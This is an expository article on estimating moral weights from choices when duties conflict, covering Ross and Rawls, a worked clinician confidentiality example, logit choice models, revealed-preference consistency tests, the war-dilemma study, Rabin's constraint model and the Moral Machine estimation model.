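# Inferring moral weights from choices when duties conflict

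## How a choice between duties can reveal their weights

A moral weight is a number for how much one duty counts against others in the choices of a person or other agent. Nobody can observe these weights directly, and people often cannot state their own. The weights they do state may not match their behavior. In a duty conflict, no available act satisfies every duty that applies, so the agent must let one give way. That choice is evidence of the agent's weights, much as a shopper's purchases are evidence of the shopper's tastes. Methods for using this evidence range from simple tests of whether a set of choices fits one fixed ordering of duties to statistical estimates of the weights. All of them use the same few ideas from moral philosophy and algebra.

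### Ross's duties

"Duty" here means a moral consideration that counts for or against an act and that other considerations can outweigh. The idea in this form comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross, who called it a "prima facie duty" in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He meant a feature of an act, such as its keeping a promise, that would settle what one ought to do if the act had no other morally significant feature. Ross apologised for the label because it suggests an appearance that closer inspection may dispel, whereas he meant something real in the situation that still counts when other considerations outweigh it. On his account, someone who misses an appointment with a friend to help accident victims does the right thing, but still has cause for compunction and owes the friend some amends.

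Ross's provisional list has seven duties: keeping promises, repairing one's past wrongs, returning services, distributing happiness by merit (justice), doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring anyone. He later included justice and self-improvement in the general duty to produce good, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties. The right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

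Ross thought the duty not to injure was more binding than the duty to do good, and he used numbers to make the same point about promises. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom one has promised nothing. Ross thought that one should keep the promise, and that only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it. One can infer the promise's weight from such cases by holding the promise fixed and increasing the good that breaking it would do until that good outweighs the promise.

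Ross never looked for that point, and he doubted that any general rule could supply it. He said only that the duties to keep promises, make reparation and return services carry a great deal of stringency, and he left the rest to judgement in the particular case. The American political philosopher John Rawls gave a reason to think that talk of weights can still be useful. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) used "intuitionism" for any view with several first principles and no rule for ranking them, and he included Ross's view. An intuitionist can accept that a graph describes how a given person balances two principles. The graph plots how far an arrangement satisfies each principle, and a curve joins the points that the person judges equally good. The slope of the curve at any point is the relative weight of the principles there. Someone who knows the curves can predict the person's judgements,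 even if the person has no formula and could not explain why the curves have that shape.

### Why only conflicts carry information

An act that satisfies every duty is consistent with any weighting of those duties. On Rawls's graph, an option that is better in both respects is better whatever the slope of the curves, so an observer who sees someone choose it learns nothing about the slope.

In clinical genetics, a test on one patient may show that a relative is at risk of a serious disease, and the patient may refuse to let the relative know. *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* allows clinicians to overrule confidentiality only where there is a "conflict of duties". It also mentions that clinicians may be able to avoid the conflict by giving the relative general information about a risk in the family without naming the patient. When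 this works, it serves both duties, so it reveals almost nothing about which one the clinician considers more important. But the relative can often guess who the patient is, and then the clinician has to choose between the duties, which gives evidence of how the clinician weighs them.

An observer learns most from choices in which the conflicting duties are close in weight. Ross would have said that duties always conflict, since probably no act does good to anyone without some harm to someone else. Even if he is right, most of these conflicts are too lopsided to be useful. Someone who keeps a promise despite a trivial harm to a stranger shows only that the promise outweighs a trivial harm, which nobody doubted.

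### The clinician's choices

Take a clinician who must either keep a patient's confidence or break it to prevent harm to others. Breaking the confidence costs one unit of the duty of confidentiality. Staying silent allows a harm of size h. Write w_C for the weight of confidentiality and w_H for the weight of one unit of harm. The two acts then have these values:

V(speak) = −w_C

V(silent) = −w_H × h

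A clinician who always picks the act with the higher value speaks when w_H × h is greater than w_C, or equivalently when h is greater than w_C / w_H. Suppose the clinician stays silent at h = 1 and h = 2 but speaks at h = 5. The silence at 2 means the ratio w_C / w_H is at least 2, and the speech at 5 means it is at most 5. Confidentiality therefore weighs between 2 and 5 times as much as a unit of harm. If the two weights sum to one, w_C is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio, which is between 2/3 and 5/6.

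The clinician's silence at h = 1 does not narrow these bounds, since anyone who stays silent at h = 2 should also stay silent at h = 1. It does serve as a consistency check, because no pair of fixed weights would fit a clinician who spoke at 1 but stayed silent at 2. To narrow the bounds, the observer needs a case with h between 2 and 5. At h = 3.5, for example, silence would raise the lower bound to 3.5, while speaking would lower the upper bound to 3.5.

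The units are somewhat questionable. Ross assumed in his promise example that good comes in definite amounts, but conceded that nobody can measure them exactly. In the clinician's case, the observer has to decide what makes one harm five times as large as another, and the bounds are only as reliable as that scale.

### Rankings, lexical priority and numbers

An observer could describe the clinician with a ranking, which is less demanding than a ratio. The ranking would be only that one unit of confidentiality counts for more than one unit of harm. That is enough to predict that the clinician stays silent at h = 1, but not what the clinician does at any larger h.

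Lexical priority is an ordering of duties in which no amount of compliance with a lower duty outweighs any breach of a higher one. Rawls took the name from the dictionary, where the second letter affects the order only of words with the same first letter. Lexical priority predicts the same choice at every level of harm.

| What the observer supposes | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 5 | h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
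| Ranking: a unit of confidentiality above a unit of harm | silent | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |
| Lexical priority of confidentiality | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Lexical priority of preventing harm | speak | speak | speak | speak |
| Weights in the ratio 3 to 1 | silent | silent | speak | speak |

The clinician who switches between 2 and 5 fits neither lexical order. A clinician who stays silent every time is harder to classify, because silence at every harm up to 50 fits lexical priority and a ratio of 50 or more equally well. Rawls noted that, in general, no continuous utility function can represent a lexical order, so no finite weight is equivalent to lexical priority. But a large enough weight will produce the same choices over any range of cases that an observer sees.

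There are also reasons to doubt that many people hold lexical priorities without exception. Rawls, who ranked basic liberties ahead of economic gains, granted that such an order is in general an approximation at best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks, on Ross's behalf, whether a massive benefit to the worst off might not justify a trivial violation of a right. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, treats lexical priority as infinitely greater weight and argues that, when a breach is only probable, such theories risk irrelevance to actual decisions, absurd demands or paradox. For example, any note in a medical file might leak, so if every chance of a breach counts, the clinician can hardly keep records. If only breaches that are certain count, the priority almost never applies.

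An observer who infers numerical weights from a switching point is also committed to predictions about breaches of other sizes. Suppose that speaking would break two equal confidences, at a cost of two units. With weights of 3 to 1, the clinician would stay silent until h passes 6. A clinician who follows the rule "keep confidences unless the harm exceeds 3" would still switch at 3, even though both clinicians make the same choices when the breach is one unit. Rawls's own curves bend, so each further loss to one principle takes a larger gain in the other to make up for it. The switching point for two units would then lie above 6. A fixed ratio is the special case in which the curves are straight lines.

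### When choices are noisy

Few people switch as cleanly as this. The same clinician may stay silent in one case and speak in another of the same size, and under strict bounds a single slip would rule out every possible weight. Most methods therefore assume a choice rule that turns values into probabilities. In the usual one, the probability of an act is proportional to exp(β × value):

P(act) = exp(β × V(act)) / (sum of exp(β × V) over all available acts)

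The choice precision β measures how reliably the decision-maker picks the act with the higher value. At β = 0, the clinician is equally likely to choose either act, whatever their values. As β grows, the clinician becomes nearly certain to choose the act with the higher value.

With two acts the rule simplifies. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides the probability of speaking by the probability of silence. The logarithm of that quotient is the log-odds:

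ln [P(speak) / P(silent)] = β × [V(speak) − V(silent)] = β × (w_H × h − w_C)

Suppose w_C is 0.75 and w_H is 0.25, a ratio of 3, and β is 4. The log-odds of speaking are then h − 3, so the probability of speaking is 0.12 at h = 1, 0.27 at h = 2, exactly 0.5 at h = 3, and 0.88 at h = 5.

The choices no longer set hard bounds on the ratio of the weights, but they still support some ratios more than others. If the three choices are independent, the probability of silence at 1, silence at 2 and speech at 5 is about 0.57 with these weights, and about 0.06 with equal weights and the same β. The three choices therefore do not exclude a ratio of 1, which lies well outside the earlier bounds, but they are more than nine times as probable under a ratio of 3.

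Doubling both weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the size of the weights and β separately. Fixing their sizes takes a convention, such as requiring the weights to sum to one. The data can still identify the ratio of the weights, because that ratio is the level of harm at which the odds are even.

Under the noisy rule, the claim that only conflicts are informative needs a small correction, because mistakes in choices without a conflict are evidence about the clinician's precision, β, though not about the relative weights. When one act satisfies both duties and the other breaches each by one unit, the log-odds of choosing the better act are β × (w_C + w_H), which equals β when the weights sum to one. At β = 4, the clinician chooses the better act about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the balance between the duties.

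In *Attitudes towards the sharing of genetic information with at-risk relatives*, Heaton and Chico (2015) used log-odds to analyse answers to a question close to the clinician's. They gave 955 staff and students of the University of Sheffield short descriptions of diseases and asked whether a relative's right to know should override the tested person's confidentiality. They then reweighted the answers to match the British population. For a preventable disease that the test showed to be slightly more likely, an estimated 50 per cent said yes if it was not serious, 62 per cent if it was serious and 72 per cent if it was fatal. In their model, the step from a non-serious to a fatal preventable disease raises a given respondent's log-odds of a more favourable answer by 1.98, which multiplies the odds by about seven. The odds across the whole population rise only about two and a half times, because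 respondents differed so much that many were on one side whatever the disease. These are opinions about what should happen, from people with no patient in front of them, so the figures don't estimate any clinician's weights.

### Policy, entropy and relative entropy

A policy specifies the probability of each act in each situation. Under the weights above, the clinician's policy is to speak with probability 0.27 when h = 2 and 0.88 when h = 5.

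Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and so how uncertain the outcome. It is the sum of −p × ln p over the outcomes. For the clinician at h = 5 this gives

−0.88 × ln 0.88 − 0.12 × ln 0.12 ≈ 0.37

At h = 3, the two acts are equally likely, so entropy reaches its maximum for two outcomes, ln 2 (about 0.69). It would be zero for a clinician who always spoke.

Entropy also measures the observer's uncertainty about the weights. Suppose an observer thinks ratios of 1 and 3 are equally likely and rules out all others, again with β = 4. The entropy is then 0.69. After the three choices, Bayes's rule gives the ratio of 3 a probability of about 0.90, and the entropy falls to 0.31.

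Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. For a distribution p and a reference distribution q, it is the sum of p × ln(p / q). Compare the clinician's policy at h = 5 with a coin toss:

0.88 × ln(0.88 / 0.5) + 0.12 × ln(0.12 / 0.5) ≈ 0.33

Relative entropy is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it depends on the direction of the comparison. With the coin toss as p and the clinician's policy as q, it is 0.43. It is infinite if q gives no chance to something that can happen under p. For example, it is infinite if p is the policy of a clinician who speaks once in a thousand cases and q is the rule "never speak".

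### What the observer has to assume

All of these calculations require more than the choices themselves. The observer must know which duties apply and what the decision-maker believed. The weights must stay the same from one choice to the next, and the choices must reflect them.

An observer who misses one of the duties in a conflict will misjudge the weight of the others. The European recommendations point out that the relative may also be the clinician's patient, in which case the clinician's duty to that relative as a patient prevails. An observer who overlooked this would see the clinician break a confidence to prevent a modest harm and wrongly conclude that the clinician cares little for confidentiality.

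The inferred weights depend just as much on the clinician's beliefs. Rawls described moral principles as yielding judgements only together with a person's beliefs and knowledge of the circumstances. Suppose the clinician thought each harm only 50 per cent likely and weighed it accordingly. The clinician then stayed silent at h = 2 because of an expected harm of only 1, and spoke at h = 5 because of an expected harm of 2.5, so the bounds on the ratio drop from 2 and 5 to 1 and 2.5. The survey shows how much support for disclosure can depend on what it would achieve. Heaton and Chico estimated support for overriding confidentiality at 72 per cent when a fatal disease is preventable and 46 per cent when it is not.

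A duty's weight may not be stable across cases, since Ross held that how binding each duty is depends on the circumstances. If confidentiality mattered more to the clinician in the second case than in the third, the lower and upper bounds apply to different weights and don't give a range for either one.

The last requirement is probably the hardest to meet. A clinician may stay silent for fear of a lawsuit or because silence is routine on the ward, or may speak because a supervisor is watching. Rawls proposed setting aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. That is sensible advice for a philosopher choosing which judgements to trust, but someone working from a record of acts often cannot tell which acts to exclude.

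### The weights people have and the weights they ought to have

Even a perfect inference would yield only the weights that a person has. Rawls noted that a mathematical function may describe how someone balances principles without giving any reason to think the balance is correct. He called an intuitionist account of justice "half a conception" because it leaves the weights unexplained. In his example, the wages that existing institutions settle on amount to a particular weighting of skill, effort, risk and need. But wages normally also reflect who has power, so they may not match anyone's idea of a fair wage, even that of the people who set them.

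Ross saw a closer link between description and justification. He took the moral convictions of thoughtful people to be the data of ethics, as perceptions are the data of a science, and would discard a conviction only when it conflicts with others that better survive reflection. On that view, a careful description of how people weigh duties is some evidence of how they should weigh them. But his data were convictions held after reflection, and an act doesn't always express such a conviction. If the clinician who spoke at h = 5 decides a week later that speaking was a mistake, the inferred weights still describe what the clinician did, but the clinician now rejects them.

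## Testing whether choices fit one fixed ordering of duties

A statistical procedure will produce weights even for someone who decided every case by tossing a coin. So before estimating weights, an observer should ask whether any fixed ordering of the options could have led to the choices. Economists studying consumers developed a test for this, under the name revealed preference. If a person picks one option when another was available, the choice reveals that the person ranks the first at least as high as the second. The observer needs to know only what was available and what the person picked.

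### Cycles and the generalized axiom

Suppose someone breaks a promise in order to repair a past wrong. Later they leave a similar wrong unrepaired to help a stranger, and then turn a similar stranger away to keep a similar promise. Any two of these choices fit a fixed ordering of duties, but all three together form a cycle, with reparation above promise-keeping, helping above reparation, and promise-keeping above helping. If the person had helped the stranger in the third case, all three choices would have fit an ordering with helping first, reparation second, and promise-keeping third.

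Someone who ranks all three duties exactly equal could make this cycle of choices, or any others, without inconsistency. Ruling out this explanation requires evidence of strict preference. The test can get that evidence from options that vary in amount, if we assume that more of each good is better.

Suppose two charity directors have both promised to fund school places in one village and also want to send tents to flood victims elsewhere. Each has a budget of 12, and prices differ between two cases.

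| | Case 1: a place costs 1, a tent costs 2 | Case 2: a place costs 2, a tent costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Director A | 4 places, 4 tents | 2 places, 8 tents |
| Director B | 2 places, 5 tents | 5 places, 2 tents |

Director B's choices are inconsistent. In case 1, B chose 2 places and 5 tents, but could have bought the 5 places and 2 tents chosen in case 2 for 9 and spent the remaining 3 on more of either. B must therefore strictly prefer 2 places and 5 tents to 5 places and 2 tents. By the same reasoning, B's choice in case 2 implies the opposite strict preference.

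Director A's choices are consistent. In case 2, A could have had 4 places and 4 tents for exactly 12 but chose 2 places and 8 tents, so A ranks the chosen option at least as high. In case 1, A could not afford 2 places and 8 tents, which would have cost 18, so A's choice there does not contradict the ranking.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this check to any number of cases:

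1. For each choice, find every other chosen option that the person could have afforded at the time. The person ranks the choice at least as high as each of these.
2. Join these rankings into chains. If x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.
3. Look for a contradiction: a chain that puts x at least as high as y, although the person once picked y when x would have cost less than the whole budget.

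Let p_s · x be the cost of option x at the prices of case s, and let w_s be the budget there. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) states GARP as the requirement that p_s · x_t ≥ w_s whenever x_t ranks at least as high as x_s by some chain. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP if and only if maximising some utility function, a rule that scores every option, would have led to them.

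A pass-or-fail result is crude, so economists also measure how badly choices fail. One measure, the critical cost efficiency index, shrinks every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. Director B's contradictions disappear once the budgets fall below 9, so B's index is 9/12, or 0.75. A consistent person scores 1. *Revealed Rationality* points out that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if one of the comparisons holds with exact equality.

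### The war dilemma

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) applied the test to moral judgements. Most moral dilemmas in psychology are all or nothing, such as whether to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five. The researchers wanted a dilemma with options in between.

In the dilemma, country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die but almost no civilians. If A's bombing kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender immediately and almost no soldiers will die. A can also combine the two approaches, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. The soldiers are conscripts, and the civilians opposed the war. Participants were asked what they felt was morally right.

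Across the 21 scenarios, the number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and the trade-off rate, measured as soldiers saved per civilian killed, ranged from 1.17 to 7. The researchers rounded deaths to whole millions, so each scenario had two to seven options. Six offered only the two extremes.

The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016 and paid them a dollar each. Everyone answered all 21 scenarios twice. One round used the baseline description. In the other, 845 participants were told that the civilians supported the war, and 900 were told that the soldiers had volunteered.

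The researchers then counted each person's GARP violations within each round, where the maximum was 152. They compared the counts with several kinds of simulated participant. Random responders picked any option. A second kind took each answer from the real answers to that scenario, independently of the other scenarios, so that it responded to the price as people did on average but had no ordering of its own. A third copied a perfectly consistent person and then changed one answer at random. The fourth made consistent extreme judgements and added compromises by mistake, as often as real people made them. In the baseline round, the results were:

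| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who made any compromise | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Random responders | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: responds to price, no ordering | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent, with one slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: extreme, with mistaken compromises | 39% | 62% | 3 |

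The second row is more informative, because the 367 people who gave the same extreme answer all 21 times in both rounds could not have violated GARP. The 71 per cent of participants who compromised in at least one round did so 58 per cent of the time when a compromise was available, so they had many opportunities to violate it.

Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a formula to the average answers. Its parameter α is the weight of civilians' lives, with 0.5 meaning equal concern for civilians and soldiers. It was 0.61 in the baseline, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians supported the war. A second parameter, σ, measures how readily the answers shift as the exchange rate between civilians' and soldiers' lives changes, and it was about 2 throughout. With σ rounded to 2, the best choice under the baseline formula is to spare about 2.0 million civilians and save about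 2.9 million soldiers in the opening scenario. However, this result describes an average, which can look like a compromise even when individuals choose opposite extremes.

The change in α also limits the scope of the consistency result. Most people kept to one ordering within a round, but 78 per cent gave different answers in the two rounds. Pooling cases with different morally relevant facts could make someone's choices look contradictory even if they are consistent about each kind of case.

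These findings concern judgements, not conduct. Participants in the study did not have to carry out their choices, answer for the results or give anything up. Guzmán and colleagues say that such judgements inform behaviour without determining it. Some evidence about conduct comes from experiments in which people divide real money between themselves and others. In *Moral Costs and Rational Choice Theory*, Cox, List and colleagues describe recent results of this kind as largely consistent with rational choice theory, though the results challenge the usual assumption that people prefer mixtures to extremes. But these experiments set generosity against self-interest, and people who choose consistently in them may not do so when two duties conflict.

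### What a pass leaves open

Director A's choices pass, but they do not determine how A weighs the two duties. One formula that fits them multiplies places^(1/3) by tents^(2/3). Maximising it means always spending a third of the budget on places and two thirds on tents, as A did both times. Another takes the smaller of two sums:

min(places + 2 × tents, 2 × places + tents)

This formula treats places and tents symmetrically. Both of A's choices give it a value of 12, the most that either budget allows. The two formulas give different results when prices change. If both goods cost 1, the first is highest at 4 places and 8 tents, and the second at 6 of each. So two consistent choices don't show whether A gives tents more weight or treats the two goods alike. More cases would narrow the possibilities.

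The choices rule out a fixed ratio of weights, in which one place is always worth the same number of tents. Someone with a fixed ratio has reason to buy both goods at only one price ratio. At any other, they should spend everything on the good that offers more value for money. Person A bought both at two different price ratios, so in any trade-off that fits A's choices, the number of tents worth one place must vary with the amounts of each.

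Some choices can satisfy GARP and still look unreasonable. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) gives the example of someone who picks a gamble that pays 1 in one state of the world over a gamble that pays 2 in another. The second gamble is better by first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff and a better chance of reaching some. A single choice like this passes GARP because there is no other choice for it to contradict. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) therefore adds separate tests for dominance and for expected utility. The same caution applies to duties under risk, because a person could be consistently careless about the chance of serious harm.

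Passing the test also doesn't show how the person reached the choices, which researchers dispute. The psychologist Joshua Greene explains moral dilemmas as a conflict between an emotional alarm that forbids harm and slower reasoning that counts the lives saved. He and Fiery Cushman suggested that the alarm is non-negotiable, in which case people would choose only extremes. When the war results came out, Greene replied that his model does not rule out compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that no version of the model can explain compromises that are consistent with one another. They attribute such compromises to a mental system that scores every available option and picks the one that feels most right.

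The high rate of compromise counts against a strictly non-negotiable alarm, but the consistency of people's choices is weaker evidence for a system that weighs values. Guzmán and colleagues argue that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises, and that deliberate reasoning could not either, since a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But someone who always chose the midpoint, sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers, would not need to remember any earlier choices. Apart from the rounding to whole millions, this rule satisfies GARP, because the midpoint always maximises the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. Not everyone can have followed the rule, since the average share of soldiers saved rose with the number saved per civilian. However, a count of GARP violations would not distinguish someone who followed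 it from someone who weighed each case.

### Duties as constraints

A deeper objection is that some duties limit what a person may do and can't be traded against other aims. On this view, a person who refuses to kill civilians pursues other aims within that limit, rather than giving civilians' lives much more weight than soldiers' lives.

Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, models the difference between moral preferences and moral rules. An agent can do something enjoyable, worth v, that may harm others. The harm has size 1, v lies between 0 and 1, and the agent believes the harm will happen with probability q. An agent with moral preferences subtracts the expected harm from the pleasure, which leaves v − q, and goes ahead when q is no greater than v. An agent with a moral rule goes ahead and enjoys the full v when q is no greater than some limit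 y, and abstains when q is above y.

If y equals v, the two agents make the same choice at every level of belief, so no consistency test on choices with fixed beliefs can tell them apart. They differ in their attitude to evidence. In Rabin's summary, "People pursue preferences; they seek to circumvent constraints." The first agent cares about the harm itself and always welcomes free information about it, while the second wants only permission to go ahead.

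The difference is easiest to see when evidence of any quality is free. Suppose v is 0.4 and both agents initially think harm is 20 per cent likely. The preference agent finds out the truth, goes ahead in the 80 per cent of cases where the activity is harmless, and never causes harm. The rule agent is already within the limit, so it gathers no evidence, always goes ahead, and causes harm 20 per cent of the time.

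Now suppose both agents start with a 70 per cent probability of harm. The preference agent again finds out the truth and goes ahead 30 per cent of the time. The rule agent looks for evidence just favourable enough to let it go ahead. The best such evidence lowers the probability of harm to exactly 40 per cent half the time, and otherwise shows that harm is certain. The rule agent therefore goes ahead half the time and causes harm in 20 per cent of all cases. Rabin proves that whatever evidence costs, the rule agent is at least as likely as the preference agent to cause harm.

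In Rabin's model, a constraint limits self-interest. The same reasoning could apply to two duties if a person pursues one and treats the other as a limit. For example, a clinician who wants to warn a relative might look for signs that the patient would not really mind. Avoiding free evidence would then suggest a constraint, although people also avoid evidence for other reasons, such as dread. Seeking evidence would not rule out a constraint, because Rabin shows that agents who hold themselves fully responsible for how they gather evidence behave much as the preference model predicts.

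One reply is that people who follow norms still respond to what they give up by doing so. In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) treat following a norm as a value-guided choice, using terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn which acts bring reward. They cite experiments on whether altruistic giving satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) and on whether people punish others less when punishing costs more. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov describe a similar view among some economists, that people help and share partly because they want to follow social norms, and that desire can compete with others.

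If people follow a norm consistently, but less often when they must give up more to do so, an observer can represent their behavior with a weight. This is a good answer to the claim that these methods cannot be applied to norms, but it does not refute Rabin. His rule agent also goes ahead more readily as the activity becomes more valuable, because the limit y rises with v. The pattern therefore rules out a fixed constraint, but not one like Rabin's.

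### A very large weight or a true constraint

Under lexical priority, an agent never breaches the higher duty for the sake of the lower one, however much is at stake. An observer can test whether the higher duty instead has a very large finite weight by repeatedly raising the stakes for the lower duty. A single deliberate breach of the higher duty for the sake of the lower refutes lexical priority, whereas a refusal only raises the minimum weight that the higher duty could have.

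Someone who spares every civilian in the war dilemma may still give soldiers' lives some weight. Guzmán and colleagues note that a person who gave them no weight would spare every civilian in all 21 scenarios. But no scenario offered more than 7 soldiers saved per civilian sacrificed, so anyone who values a civilian's life above 7 soldiers' lives would give the same answers. That person might choose differently if each civilian death saved 50 soldiers.

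More scenarios of the same kind would not remove the problem. Afriat's theorem also implies that if a finite set of choices from budgets fits any utility function under which every option has a slightly better one nearby, it fits a continuous one too. Someone with lexical priorities would pass GARP on any finite set of budgets, so some continuous function would fit that person's choices even though, as Rawls noted, no continuous function can represent lexical priority.

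An observer can test very high ratios of harm to breach without inventing catastrophes by making the breach less probable. Suppose that a breach of the higher duty weighs as much as 10,000 units of harm. A person with this weight would refuse to prevent 1,000 units of harm if the breach were certain, but would accept a 1 per cent risk of a breach, since its expected weight is only 100 units. The person would accept any risk below 10 per cent to prevent 1,000 units, and any risk below 50 per cent to prevent 5,000. A person who followed strict lexical priority would accept no risk in either case.

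Hardly anyone could live by a duty that forbids every risk of a breach, as Huemer's argument about risk implies, so in practice a constraint probably tolerates small risks. An observer can then check whether the tolerated risk grows with the stakes. If a person accepts a 1 per cent risk of a breach but not a 2 per cent risk, whether the harm is 1,000 or 5,000, the limit looks fixed. If the tolerated risk grows in proportion to the harm, both a finite weight and a rule like Rabin's fit the choices. To tell them apart, the observer has to see whether the person avoids free evidence.

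A finite weight can explain even a refusal to take a very small risk of breaching a duty. Someone who turns down a one-in-a-million chance of a breach when it would prevent 1,000 units of harm may give the breach a weight above a billion units. This calculation also assumes that people weigh small probabilities in proportion to their size, which they may not do. A single breach at high stakes does not rule out a lexical priority either, because it could be a mistake. Repeating the cases helps distinguish the two explanations, because mistakes should occur at every level of the stakes, while breaches by someone with a finite weight should become more common as the stakes rise.

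## Estimating weights from separate dilemmas

A person whose choices pass a consistency test could still be weighing duties in many different ways. Discrete choice estimation narrows the possibilities by finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. It suits choices among a few distinct options, and it assumes that what the person does in one dilemma doesn't affect the options in the next.

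### From frequencies to weights

Suppose an observer has records of many of the clinician's past cases. The clinician spoke in 27 per cent of the cases where the harm h was 2, and in 88 per cent of those where it was 5. Under the noisy choice rule, the log-odds of speaking lie on a straight line:

ln [P(speak) / P(silent)] = (β × w_H) × h − (β × w_C)

The observer converts each frequency to log-odds:

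At h = 2: ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1

At h = 5: ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

The log-odds rise by 3 while h rises by 3, so the slope, β × w_H, is 1. Extending the line back to h = 0 gives an intercept of −3, so β × w_C is 3. Dividing β × w_C by β × w_H cancels β, so confidentiality weighs 3 times as much as a unit of harm.

A line can always pass through two points, so testing the choice rule requires a third level of harm. The line predicts that the clinician speaks in about 95 per cent of cases at h = 6, so a frequency of 60 per cent there would suggest that something in the model is wrong. Three or more points rarely fall exactly on a line, so a computer searches for the slope and intercept that make all the recorded choices most probable.

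The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of cases. With 100 cases at each of the two levels, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.6 to 3.4. With 10 cases at each level and roughly the same frequencies, it runs from about 1.9 to 4.1.

The method works poorly when a person's choices are perfectly consistent. If the clinician is always silent at h = 2 and always speaks at h = 5, a larger β always fits the record better, so no value of β fits best. The observer learns only that the ratio lies between 2 and 5, unless the calculation includes outside information about likely weights.

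### Comparing people whose precision differs

We can estimate only the products β × w_H and β × w_C from the record of choices, so we can't separate β from the size of the weights. This is harmless when we study one person, but it causes mistakes when we compare people.

Imagine a second clinician who speaks in 38 per cent of cases at h = 2 and 73 per cent at h = 5. The slope is about 0.5 and the intercept about −1.5, so the ratio is again 3. This clinician may care as much as the first about both confidentiality and harm, but choose less reliably. An observer who read the slope and intercept as weights would instead conclude that the second clinician cares half as much about each.

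The intercept can also mislead because anything that favours silence in every case, such as a general reluctance to act, has the same effect on the log-odds as a heavier duty of confidentiality.

### The Moral Machine model

Most dilemmas involve more than two considerations. The usual extension gives each option a value equal to a weighted sum of its features, and the difference between the two sums determines the log-odds. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied this to the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either way somebody dies. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

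The model works in four steps:

1. It lists who would survive each outcome, using the site's 20 characters (an old man, a female doctor, a dog and so on), and records whether they are passengers or pedestrians and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
2. It converts that list into counts of 18 more abstract features, such as "young", "female" and "doctor". A female doctor adds one to both "female" and "doctor".
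3. It multiplies each count by the respondent's weight for that feature and adds up the results. Kim and colleagues call these weights "moral principles".
4. It turns the difference between the two totals into a probability of swerving, using the same S-shaped curve as in the clinician's case.

A session on the site has 13 dilemmas, far too few to estimate 18 weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution for their group, such as a country. The model estimates each member's weights together with the group's average weights, how much its members differ, and which weights tend to go together. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a person's answer about an infant also shifts the estimate of how much they value pregnant women.

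A simplified case shows how the group affects an individual's estimate. Suppose the group's average weight for a feature is 1, with a variance of 1. One member's answers suggest a weight of 3, but they are so few that this estimate has a variance of 3. Averaging the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives (1/1 + 3/3) / (1/1 + 1/3) = 1.5. The member's answers move the estimate only a quarter of the way from the group's average to 3. More answers suggesting the same weight would move it further.

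To test the model, Kim and colleagues used the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents. They fitted the model to the first eight answers from samples of 4 to 128 people and predicted the other five. Accuracy improved as the samples grew, but not for a version that treated respondents as unrelated, because in that version one person's answers carry no information about another's. Response times also supported the model. A group of 1,727 American respondents answered faster when the model gave one option a clear advantage, and more slowly when it put the probability of swerving near a half.

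This model has no separate β, so differences in precision end up in the weights. A respondent who clicks carelessly will appear to have small weights on everything. If respondents differed only in how carefully they answered, the more careful ones would appear to have larger weights on everything, and the model would find correlations between the weights on features that have no moral connection. The correlation between infancy and pregnancy probably reflects a real link, but the size of any such correlation is hard to interpret.

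### What later studies changed

In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) worried that visitors to a game-like website might not take the questions seriously. She refitted the model to a laboratory study in which 201 people drove a virtual car and had to steer into one of two lanes. The model predicted 82 per cent of choices. Its accuracy improved when she loosened the assumption that individuals cluster tightly around the group's average.

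Sivill also tried the model on 20 more varied dilemmas, on subjects from coma patients to bear attacks. No obvious list of features covers them all. Accuracy rose as she used more features to describe the dilemmas, up to seven, and then fell. With eleven, the calculation did not converge. Choosing features is easier for the Moral Machine because its designers built every dilemma from the same small set of parts.

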